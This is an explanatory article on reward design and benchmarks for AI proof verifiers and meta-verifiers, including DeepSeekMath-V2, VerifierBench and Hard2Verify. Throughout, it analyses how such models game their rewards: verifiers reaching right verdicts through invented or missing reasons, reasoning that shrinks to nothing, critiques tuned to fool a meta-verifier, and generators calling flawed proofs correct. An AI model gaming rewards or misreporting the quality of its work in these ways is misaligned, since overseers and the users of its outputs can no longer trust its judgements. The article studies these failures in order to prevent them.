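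A verdict is also much easier to guess than a numerical answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* about verifiers that pick the better of two responses. A mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one, but a guess between two options is right half the time. Dataset builders can drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them to require a written answer, but they can't do that with a comparison between two responses. This contrast somewhat overstates how reliable answer matching is, since experts in the *PRIME* study found that about one response in six reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. The contrast still holds for guessing, and the three-value scale is little better than two options, because a verifier that always gave 0.5 would never earn less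 than half the full reward.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compare two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models and a human expert prefer the second set. The expert gave four reasons, including that the first set leaves out the product's name and exceeds the limit. The o3 critique contains three of these reasons, while the o3-mini critique contains none and praises the second set for its emoji and for labelling its own advertisements as under 100 characters. A reward based only on the verdict would give both critiques full marks. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", which more often describes a model concealing its aims, but shallow reading is enough to explain the example.

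### Adding a grade for the critique

The remedy that Shao and colleagues chose is a third factor:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the critique. Their meta-verification prompt sets out how to arrive at it. If all the defects the critique names are false, the score is 0. If some are false and some real, it is 0.5. If all are real, or the critique names none, the score is 1, unless the critique misstates something or its score doesn't match the defects it names, which lowers it to 0.5.

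The table shows the main cases, assuming the meta-verifier applies these rules correctly. The score reward is what the verifier received before. The average of the two rewards is what it would have received if they had been added with equal weights.

| Proof is worth | What the verifier does | Score reward | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds nothing, gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
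| 1 | Invents a minor slip, gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | Invents a fatal error, gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Names the real slip, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Invents another slip, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Finds nothing, gives 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Names the real fatal error, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Names the real error and an invented one, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
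| 0 | Invents a fatal error, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | Names nothing, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Finds nothing, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A critique that cites only invented errors now gets a reward of 0, whatever its score. In the group of four, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The critique that identifies the real flaw has an advantage of +1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each.

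Multiplying the two rewards matters because the meta-verifier gives full marks to a critique that finds no errors, even when the proof is plainly wrong (last row). If the rewards were averaged, a verifier that accepted every proof without comment would always earn at least half the maximum. With multiplication, a zero for either reward makes the total zero, so a critique that finds no errors in a worthless proof earns nothing, as does one that invents errors. The reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also multiplies a term for the verdict by a term for the reasons.

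*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a reward for the critique only when the verdict is right. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns $1+\lambda R_{\text{process}}$, where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique is close enough to a human's and $\lambda$ is at most 1. A verifier therefore earns nothing by reporting no errors in a bad proof, but a right verdict with a worthless critique still earns 1. With $\lambda=1$, the four critiques in the example would earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. The two with invented errors would have an advantage of 0, so training would neither encourage nor discourage them.

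The same paper tested a version without the condition, in which a good critique earns its bonus even if the verdict is wrong. This version averaged 62.8% over seven tests. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, and the version without the condition did better on two of the tests. The reward arithmetic therefore supports making critique rewards depend on the verdict more strongly than this experiment does.

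### Flaws the critique leaves out

Shao and colleagues prompt their meta-verifier to look for falsely reported errors in a critique. It need not solve the problem or judge whether the proof is right, and it does not assess any praise in the critique. Only the score reward discourages missed errors, and only when the omission changes the score.

A critique of the crates solution could identify the confusion in step 3, omit the wrong addition in step 2, and give a score of 0. It would receive the full reward of 1 because its score is correct and the one error it identifies is real and fatal. But a generator that fixed only step 3 would replace the solution's correct answer with the wrong conclusion that Sam missed his target by 65 crates.

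Another gap in the table is that it removes the incentive to invent a reason for rejecting a proof but leaves some incentive to reject without one. On a literal reading of the rules, a verifier that gives a worthless proof 0 and names no defect earns 0.5, because its only fault is that the score doesn't match the critique. If the verifier can find no flaw in a proof, rejecting it without explanation therefore earns more on average than accepting it whenever the chance that the proof is worth 0 exceeds two in three. At 70%, rejecting earns 0.35 and accepting earns 0.30.

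Comparing critiques with expert annotations, as Kong and colleagues do, would show that the critique omitted the wrong addition in step 2. But rewarding coverage alone would again encourage the verifier to invent errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues at first rewarded their verifier for the share of the human's points that its critique included. The verifier learned to make far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse while its training reward rose. They switched to a measure that also counts how many of the verifier's points match the human's.

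### Training on right-or-wrong verdicts

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to judge proofs true or false. The reward initially depended only on whether the verdict was right, and this caused problems in practice. They note that even a random verifier earns the reward half the time, so early training can reinforce a lot of noise.

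Some of that noise had a direction. At the start, the verifiers were permissive, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections, which had to locate a flaw. GRPO as they describe it gives each response the same total weight, so every token of a 200-token acceptance counts five times as much as a token of a 1,000-token rejection. Rewarded acceptances therefore get an outsized push. DAPO weights all tokens equally, which gives the long response five times the total weight of the short one and encourages padding. Yang and colleagues mixed the two. With $|o_i|$ for the number of tokens in response $i$, each of its tokens gets the weight

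$$w_i=\eta\,\frac{1}{G\,|o_i|}+(1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{\sum_{j}|o_j|},\qquad \eta=0.6.$$

In the example, a token of the short response then counts about 2.9 times as much as a token of the long one. Without the mixture, under GRPO's weighting, the verifier's reasoning shrank to almost nothing while its reward still looked good. This is direct evidence that a verifier can earn a verdict reward with hardly any critique.

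The other problem was malformed reasoning that ended in the right verdict. In one critique that Yang and colleagues print, the verifier keeps revisiting the required output format, states several times that it will look for errors, calls the proof messy, and declares it false because of unspecified "computational mistakes". The proof is wrong, so the critique receives full reward. In the failed runs they inspected, the verifier often broke down within 5 to 10 training steps after such passages became noticeable.

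The remedy was a fluency judge, another language model that checks each critique for repetition, loops, irrelevant insertions and abrupt conclusions. A critique with any of these faults earns no reward, whatever its verdict. With both changes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps. The judge added about 20% to the training time and cost roughly $200 for the main run.

It is unclear what share of the anomalous outputs the judge caught. It flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of outputs in one stretch of training, and manual inspection gave true positive and true negative rates of about 96%. Under the usual definitions, these figures are inconsistent, because a judge with a 96% true negative rate would flag about 4% of normal outputs. The rates may instead mean that about 96% of the flagged outputs were anomalous and about 96% of the rest were normal. In that case, for every 1,000 outputs,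 the judge flagged only 6 to 20 and missed about 40 anomalous ones.

The judge doesn't check the mathematics, so it doesn't catch a fluent invented error. One of the paper's success stories contains two such errors. The problem is to prove that the second player can always win a game in which two players take turns writing S or O in a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to complete SOS wins. The proof relies on "traps", which consist of an S, two blank squares and another S, but never properly shows that the second player can build one. The trained verifier rejects the proof, citing this gap among other objections. Its critique also lists two missing definitions, of "trap" and of the symbol for a blank square, but the proof contains both.

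The verifier then rejects a true step on the grounds that the two facts in it are unrelated. The step is that if the number of empty squares is odd, some empty square has either two filled neighbours or two empty ones, counting the edge of the board as filled. This is true because if every empty square had exactly one empty neighbour, the empty squares would form pairs and their number would be even. Under the rules for $R_{\text{meta}}$, this mixture of real and invented defects should score 0.5, while a verdict reward gives it full credit. One critique can show that the verdict reward didn't prevent the model from inventing errors, but not that training on that reward caused it to.

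### When a generator acts on the critique

A right verdict with a false reason isn't good enough for a generator that has to revise its work, though it may be for someone who only wants to know whether a proof is valid. In the search that Shao and colleagues ran on their hardest problems, the generator received its earlier proofs together with critiques, preferably ones that reported defects. Suppose a generator acted on the false critique that the crates solution leaves out Thursday. It would subtract 18 crates a second time, get 120 − 73 = 47 in step 2 and 120 − 47 = 73 in step 3, and replace the right answer with 73, leaving both original errors in place.

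Invented errors can also lead a generator to ruin a sound proof. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, we can write them as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$. If a verifier wrongly flagged the second letter as an error, a generator that followed the critique might write both numbers as $2a+1$ and get $4a+2$, which proves the claim only when the two numbers are equal.

An experiment in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* suggests that critiques from a verifier trained only on verdicts can make answers worse. A verifier picked two responses by a 7-billion-parameter model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new response guided only by critiques of them. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the new responses scored 82.3% when the critiques came from a verifier trained only on verdicts, and 87.2% when they came from one also trained to match human critiques. On MATH-500, the scores were 67.0%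 and 68.4%. In a separate test on HumanEval+, keeping the response the second verifier chose from eight, without editing it, scored 86.0%. If the two critiqued responses were also picked from eight, then following the verdict-trained verifier's critiques gave worse results than keeping that unedited response, even with a strong model doing the editing.

The reward formula alone cannot tell us how often a verifier invents errors. Finding the real flaw may be the easiest way to tell that a proof deserves a 0, in which case rewarding only the score would still mostly reinforce true critiques. Invented errors become more likely when easier-to-spot signs, such as the problem's difficulty or the proof's style, predict the expert's score nearly as well. Measuring how often a verifier invents errors requires experts who have read the same proofs. When Kong and colleagues required critiques to agree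 with such experts, the average true negative rate of eleven models fell by 12.3 points, though that drop reflects incomplete critiques as well as false ones.

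## How often a right verdict rests on a wrong reason

The 12.3-point fall comes from VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests verifiers. It contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, each annotated by an expert. Kong and colleagues had eleven models assess every proof four times without a reference solution and list its errors. They scored the responses first on the verdict alone and then on the reasons as well.

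### Grading the reasons against an expert's

The experts, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, recorded the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. In one published example, a model tries to prove that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. It shows that only a circle meets a condition that any shortest curve must meet, and concludes that the circle is shortest. The expert marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The proof also mixes up two sign conventions four steps earlier, an error the expert marked as recoverable.

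The meta-verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with human experts on 96.7% of the grades they checked. For the circle proof, its four grades would work like this:

| Verifier's response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Rejects the proof, names both errors and adds nothing false | 1 |
| Rejects it for the fatal error but misses the sign slip | 0.75 |
| Rejects it for the sign slip alone | 0.5 |
| Rejects it for an error that isn't there | 0.5 |
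| Accepts it | 0 |

The stricter TNR is the average of these grades over all invalid proofs, not a share of proofs. A verifier that rejected every invalid proof for invented reasons would still score 50. The last column below shows the stricter TNR divided by the ordinary TNR, which is the average grade of a correct rejection. The other columns are percentages.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR, verdict only | TNR, with reasons | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons | Average grade of a right rejection |
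|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 0.80 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 0.83 |
| Average of all eleven | 85.3 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 66.8 | 57.8 | 0.79 |

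GPT-5.5-xhigh averages 0.75 out of 1 on its right rejections, but this average doesn't show how many of them lacked an adequate reason. It would be 0.75 if every right rejection had found the fatal error and missed a minor one, or if half the critiques were perfect and the other half cited only invented or trivial errors. The share of its right rejections with badly matched reasons could therefore be anything from zero to about a half. For the eleven models together, the upper limit is 43%. That figure can include critiques that name a real but secondary flaw, because they get the same 0.5 as critiques that name a false one.

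Claude-Opus-4.8 rejects few bad proofs, but when it does, its reasons match the experts' well, possibly because it rejects only the obvious cases. Its grade of 0.92 may also be slightly too high, because the two scorings differ on which proofs it accepted, with a TPR of 96.4 in one and 93.8 in the other.

The absolute rates were measured on difficult proofs. Kong and colleagues had another model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge candidate proofs several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. A verifier that misses a quarter of the bad proofs in this collection might miss far fewer in an ordinary batch.

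### Too strict with some gaps and too lenient with others

GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 95 proofs and wrongly accepted 112 in the responses that Kong and colleagues analysed. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the weaker model, wrongly rejected only 17 but wrongly accepted 251. Its high true positive rate (TPR) mostly reflects a tendency to accept proofs.

Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 95 false rejections to excessive strictness. The model rejected proofs for skipping a routine step, using an equivalent convention or choosing awkward notation. In one typical case, a verifier rejects a stability argument because it uses a standard linear approximation without rederiving it. These critiques resemble the one that failed the crates solution for not mentioning Friday, since the omission is real but doesn't justify the verdict.

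GPT-5.5-xhigh also accepted 112 bad proofs. Of these, 51 contained an unjustified logical leap, often introduced by a word such as "clearly", and 14 left out a necessary case or derivation. The model therefore flagged some gaps that a mathematician would accept and missed others that invalidate the proof. Telling it to be more lenient would probably make it flag fewer harmless gaps but miss more serious ones.

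To see whether good provers make good verifiers, Kong and colleagues compared how well the eleven models proved 31 doctoral-level problems with how well they verified 91 proofs of those problems. They ranked the models by proof-writing skill and by each verification measure, then calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Proof-writing skill correlated at 0.784 with the stricter TNR, −0.492 with TPR and only 0.214 with balanced F1. Strong provers caught more bad proofs but also tended to reject more good ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover, accepted 53.3% of the valid proofs in this subset, compared with 96.5% for Claude-Opus-4.8, and had a lower balanced F1.

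With eleven models, only the first of those correlations is clearly different from zero. Two of the eleven are the same model at different effort settings, and an automatic verifier scored the proof writing. The result still fits the error analysis, because a model that can't construct an argument will often fail to detect a missing step in it.

None of these comparisons can identify the cause of a bad critique. The eleven models had already been trained with different methods and data, so the results don't show whether rewarding verdicts led to low marks for reasoning, or whether rewarding sound reasoning would raise those marks. Testing this requires a training experiment in which only the reward changes, and Kong and colleagues ran one on their own verifier.

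### Right verdict, wrong step

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, asks a verifier to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The verifier gets credit for a flawed solution only if it correctly identifies that step. This is a cruder test of the verifier's reasons than VerifierBench, but it is easier to interpret. Most ProcessBench problems have a single final answer, and Pandit and colleagues estimate that only about a tenth are open-ended.

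Hard2Verify sets the same task, finding the first error in a solution, on harder problems. It has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. A team of 52 annotators judged all 1,860 steps with access to the official solutions, and their annotations then went through three rounds of review. They found 42 solutions sound and 158 flawed. Llama 3.3 70B, which had a balanced F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5 on Hard2Verify. It accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions but found the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones.

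Pandit and colleagues also asked verifiers to judge every step, and counted a solution as rejected if the verifier marked any step wrong. We can use their published rates to calculate how many correct rejections also correctly identified the first wrong step.

| Verifier | Flawed solutions rejected, of 158 | First error placed correctly | Share of right rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 72% |
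| GPT-OSS-120B | 126 | 81 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 27 | 30% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look almost equal at catching flawed solutions if judged only on their verdicts, with 148 correct rejections for GPT-5 and 143 for Gemini. They differ much more in how often they locate the error correctly. GPT-5 placed it at the wrong step in 41 of its correct rejections, and Gemini did so in 62.

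When a verifier rightly rejects a solution but misplaces the first error, it has either flagged a sound step too early or missed the real error and objected to a later step. Steps that build on a mistake also count as wrong, so a verifier that misses the original error has many more chances to reject the solution. Based on the published rates, Claude Sonnet 4 misplaced the first error in 55 right rejections but wrongly flagged only 27 sound steps in the whole benchmark, so in at least 28 of the 55 it must have missed the first error and caught a later step. The same calculation is inconclusive for GPT-5, which wrongly flagged 61 sound steps.

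Correctly locating an error is only a proxy for correctly explaining it. A critique that points to the right step but misdescribes the error would still count as a success in the table.

Hard2Verify also separates rejecting sound steps from accepting wrong ones, a distinction that a single score would hide. Weak generative verifiers miss errors. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 98% of sound steps but caught only 14% of wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues also examined some of the errors that a stronger open model, Seed-OSS-36B, missed. In one case, a solution proved an equality at one point and then claimed it held for the whole polynomial, much as the second attempt at the odd-numbers proof generalised from two examples. The verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

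Process reward models had the opposite problem when judging complete solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 87% of sound steps but only 44% of sound solutions. Solutions in the benchmark average about nine steps, and one false alarm rejects the whole solution, so a modest error rate per step becomes a large one per solution. The 44% is a rough figure because, judging by the published fractions, it is probably 8 solutions out of 18.

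### False alarms in a medical fact-checker

Invented errors are easier to count when the verifier checks one claim at a time, because refuting a claim also identifies the error. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited such a verifier in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into separate claims. For each claim about the guidelines, GPT-4.1-mini then read five retrieved passages from the European Society of Cardiology and labeled the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.

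Across four ways of retrieving passages and three runs of each, the verifier refuted 606 claims on its first pass. A manual audit sorted them as follows:

| What the audit found | Refutations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 46.9% |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines | 235 | 38.8% |
| The claim was right according to another source, and the guidelines didn't contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
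| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6.1% |

Fewer than half of the 606 refutations identified a real hallucination. The share ranged from 44.7% to 50.6%, depending on the retrieval method. Many of the refutations concern the same claim in different runs. They cover 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were hallucinations. This share is lower because false refutations were less likely to recur across the four retrieval methods.

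Base rates mainly explain why these figures seem to contradict the mathematics benchmarks, where most verifiers err by accepting too much. A clinician reviewed 100 of the claims that the verifier had supported, without seeing its verdicts. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 supported claims, or about 450, were wrong. Combined with the audit, this suggests that the verifier supported about 98% of the correct claims on which it gave a definite verdict, and refuted only about 39% of the wrong ones. The second figure could be anywhere from 23% to 75%, given the uncertainty in the clinician's sample. These rates are typical of a lenient verifier. Its refutations are still mostly unreliable because correct claims were so much more common than wrong ones that the 2% it refuted outnumbered the wrong claims it caught.

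The same arithmetic applies to proofs. Once the generator improves enough to write few bad proofs, most of a verifier's alarms can be false even if it rarely invents errors.

Some of the false refutations led to new errors when GPT-5.4 rewrote the answers to pass the verifier. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had mistakenly refuted, 15 were wrong after the rewriting. The final answers contained 49 real errors that the verifier flagged, 17 of which the rewriting had introduced.

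Masimov and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 refuted claims against the same passages. It agreed with 234 of the 284 refutations that the audit upheld, but also with 113 of the 235 that the audit called verifier errors, so the two models share many mistakes. Keeping only the refutations that both models supported would raise the share of real hallucinations from 47% to 61%, but would also discard 50 correct refutations.

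The audit relied on very few people. One clinician, also an author of the paper, reviewed the 62 claims provisionally labelled as hallucinations and moved three to another category. She didn't check the claims labelled as verifier errors in the same way, and if any of those were real hallucinations, the audit made the verifier look worse than it was. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small model by current standards, so its rate of false alarms may not apply to stronger verifiers.

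### How strict the experts are

A benchmark counts a rejection as a false alarm when the experts considered the proof sound, so the count depends on how carefully they read and which errors they tolerated. VerifierBench treats a proof as valid only if the expert recorded no errors, even though under its annotation guide recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof. If someone fixed the fatal step in the circle proof but left the sign error, the benchmark would count a verifier that accepted the proof as having missed an error. VerifierBench has no middle verdict like the 0.5 that Shao and colleagues would give such a proof.

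This rule affects the results for strong models. Of the 112 bad proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, 11 contained a step that cited the wrong earlier step or lemma for a correct statement. Yet most of its false rejections also concerned small defects. To score well, a verifier must reject proofs for the slips that the experts wrote down and overlook the ones they let pass. Kong and colleagues don't report how often two experts agreed on which slips to let pass.

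The experts may also have been wrong about some of the proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* includes a manual review of cases where a verifier rejected an olympiad solution that human graders had given full marks. The verifiers had checked each solution as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces, rejecting it if any check found a flaw. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, the reviewers found that 9 were for critical errors the graders had overlooked, 9 were for minor errors and 2 were unwarranted. Of 10 rejections by Gemini 3 Pro, 8 were for critical errors. Of 20 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, 18 were unwarranted.

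The samples are small, and the reviewers had a stake in the outcome because they had designed the verification method. Even so, the contrast between the models is too large to dismiss. Apparent false alarms from a weak verifier are usually real errors by the verifier, but when a strong verifier seems to raise one, the label may be wrong instead. Some of the 94 "over-strict" rejections in VerifierBench could also be due to wrong labels, because the classification there took the experts' verdict as given.

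Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how far expert graders disagree. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in national selection for it, marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

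$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,$$

which gives $p\approx 0.05$. That may be optimistic. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, and an error that is hard to see can escape both judges. Such cases count as agreement.

Most of the judges also used summaries from OpenAI's o4-mini that pointed out possible flaws without giving a verdict. VerifierBench's annotators saw model-written assessments too, but were told not to trust them. Either practice could bias the labels towards errors that models detect. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the judges' after the summaries were introduced.

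GPT-5 agreed with the judges' verdicts on 90.8% of proofs, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. If 5% of the judges' labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are unrelated to the judges' mistakes, GPT-5's true accuracy is about 95%. A perfect verifier would then agree with only 95% of the labels. Labels this noisy are good enough to distinguish GPT-5 from a weak verifier, but not to reliably rank two strong verifiers that differ by a few points.

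## How DeepSeekMath-V2 trained and used a meta-verifier

Training for *DeepSeekMath-V2* began with expert labels for proofs and critiques, but its last two rounds relied on automatic labels alone. Along the way, Shao and colleagues trained models for four jobs:

| Model | Learns from | Earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| First verifier | Proofs that experts scored | Matching the expert's score |
| Meta-verifier | Critiques that experts graded | Matching the expert's grade |
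| Retrained verifier | Both of these sets | On proofs, matching the score with a critique that the meta-verifier approves; on critiques, matching the grade |
| Generator | Contest problems | A proof that the verifier scores highly, and an accurate critique of that proof |

### Expert labels for proofs and critiques

Shao and colleagues collected the 17,503 problems from the contest archive of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, olympiad team selection tests, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof.

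A variant of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, DeepSeek's general reasoning model, wrote the proofs. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of mistakes because its training had not focused on theorem proving. The researchers therefore had it revise each proof over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample from different branches of mathematics on the three-value scale. Under the rubric, a proof that cites a result from a published paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result.

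The first verifier started from a DeepSeek model already fine-tuned on reasoning in mathematics and code. The researchers used GRPO to train it to match the experts' scores. Experts then graded a set of the verifier's critiques, also at 0, 0.5 or 1. For each defect named in a critique, they checked whether it exists and whether the critique analyses it accurately. A critique of the crates solution might object to the addition in step 2 but give the sales as 75 instead of 65. The defect would then count as unreasonable, even though the critique points to the right step.

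The graded critiques became the training data for the meta-verifier. Given a problem, a proof and a critique, it summarizes the critique's faults and then grades the critique. Its reward depends on the format of its response and on how close its grade is to the expert's.

This reward has the same weakness that meta-verification is meant to fix. A meta-verifier can earn full reward for correctly giving a critique 0 even if it names the wrong fault. The damage is limited because only the grade enters the verifier's reward, so no other model uses the meta-verifier's explanation. But bad reasons can still lead to bad grades later. For example, if false critiques in the training data tended to be vague, a meta-verifier could do well by marking down vagueness, and would then approve a false critique that was precise.

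Shao and colleagues don't report how many proofs or critiques the experts judged, so we can't compare the cost of these labels with that of the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K.

### Retraining the verifier

The researchers then trained an improved verifier on both sets of expert labels. When it judged a proof, they now multiplied its score reward by the meta-verifier's grade of its critique. They also trained it to grade critiques, using the same reward as for the meta-verifier. The resulting model could do either task, depending on its prompt.

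During reinforcement learning the verifier keeps writing new critiques, and each needs its own grade, so the expert-graded critiques could not supply the new reward directly. A trained meta-verifier can grade the new critiques without an expert's annotation of the proof, whereas the reward Kong and colleagues used to train their verifier requires that annotation.

Using the meta-verifier this way carries a risk, because it learned from critiques by the first verifier, and training then changes how the verifier writes. The more the verifier's critiques differ from those the experts graded, the less the meta-verifier's accuracy on the old critiques predicts its accuracy on the new ones.

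### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained just as accurate. Shao and colleagues report no other direct measurement of meta-verification.

Critiques are graded at 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of them got 0 or that 30% got 0.5, with the rest getting 1. At an average of 0.96, the corresponding shares are 4% and 8%. Either way, the share of faulty critiques fell by almost three quarters.

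Critiques that report no defects raise both averages, because the meta-verifier normally gives them 1 even if the proof is wrong. If, for example, 40% of critiques reported no defects both before and after the change, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.75 to 0.93. That would be a larger improvement than the published averages show, but from a lower starting level.

The main problem with the result is that the meta-verifier did the grading, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from that same meta-verifier. Take a made-up set of 100 critiques, of which 80 are sound and 20 false. The meta-verifier spots 15 of the false ones and gives them 0, and gives everything else 1, for an average of 0.85. Two very different changes could raise that average to 0.96:

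- The verifier replaces 11 of the 15 detectable false critiques with sound ones. The share of sound critiques rises from 80% to 91%.
- The verifier replaces the same 11 with false critiques that the meta-verifier doesn't spot. The share of sound critiques stays at 80%.

Testing on held-out proofs can't distinguish between these cases, because the meta-verifier would make the same mistakes on the new proofs. Using another grader can help tell them apart, as it did in the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues. Experts could have settled the matter by grading a sample of critiques from before and after the change, but Shao and colleagues report no such grades.

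At least some of the gain is probably real. Many invented errors are easy to check against the solution's text, such as the claim that the crates solution leaves out Thursday's sales. False claims like that would be hard to disguise, and a verifier could more easily stop making them.

The average also doesn't show how many errors the verifier missed. A verifier could raise its grade by reporting only the defects it is surest of, since the meta-verifier doesn't penalise omissions. The unchanged score accuracy suggests that the retrained verifier still found enough errors to judge the proofs as well as before, but it could have reported fewer of the smaller errors that a generator would need to fix.

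Meta-verification did not improve the verifier's verdicts on this test. Its benefits should appear when another model uses the verifier's critiques. Measuring them would require training one generator with the original verifier and another with the retrained one, then comparing their proofs. The paper reports no such experiment, so the final model's successes don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

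### Rewarding the generator for judging its own proof

When a verifier is available, the simplest reward for a generator is the verifier's score for its proof. Shao and colleagues started with that reward. They found that the generator could improve a proof in response to outside criticism, but when it had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

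They therefore required each response to contain a proof and a critique of it, in the verifier's format and with a score. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\big),$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the generator gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the generator's critique. The retrained verifier supplies both $s$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$, using its two roles. With the format in order, and assuming the verifier judges correctly, the main cases are these:

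| Proof is worth | What the self-critique does | Reward for the proof | Reward for the self-critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds nothing, gives 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Invents a minor slip, gives 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Names the real slip, gives 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Finds nothing, gives 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Names the real fatal error, gives 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
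| 0 | Invents a fatal error, gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Finds nothing, gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher one for fixing it. If it finds a fatal error in its proof, it can get 0.24 by reporting the error, or 1.00 by repairing the proof and then assessing it correctly.

The weights also ensure that a worse proof can't earn more than a better one by being easier to assess. A sound proof always earns at least 0.76, a half-right one between 0.38 and 0.62, and a failed one at most 0.24. When the two weights add up to 1, these ranges don't overlap as long as the proof's weight is above two thirds. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a failed proof with an accurate critique would earn 0.40, while a half-right proof with a worthless critique would earn only 0.30. Shao and colleagues don't explain why they chose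 0.76.

#### What the generator learns when every proof fails

Rewarding the self-critique also lets the generator learn from problems it can't solve. Suppose all four attempts at a problem fail. If only the proof counted, every reward would be 0 and GRPO would have no signal. If one attempt identifies its fatal error and the other three claim success, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. These advantages would be the same if the first attempt had solved the problem and earned 1.

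The division makes a large difference here. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a general model that DeepSeek released shortly afterwards, describes a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average. With that version, the advantages would be +0.18 and −0.06, and the training signal for self-assessment would be much weaker than the signal for solving a problem.

The generator's prompt also includes the rubric used to score its work, a statement that the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct, and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

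#### When the verifier is wrong

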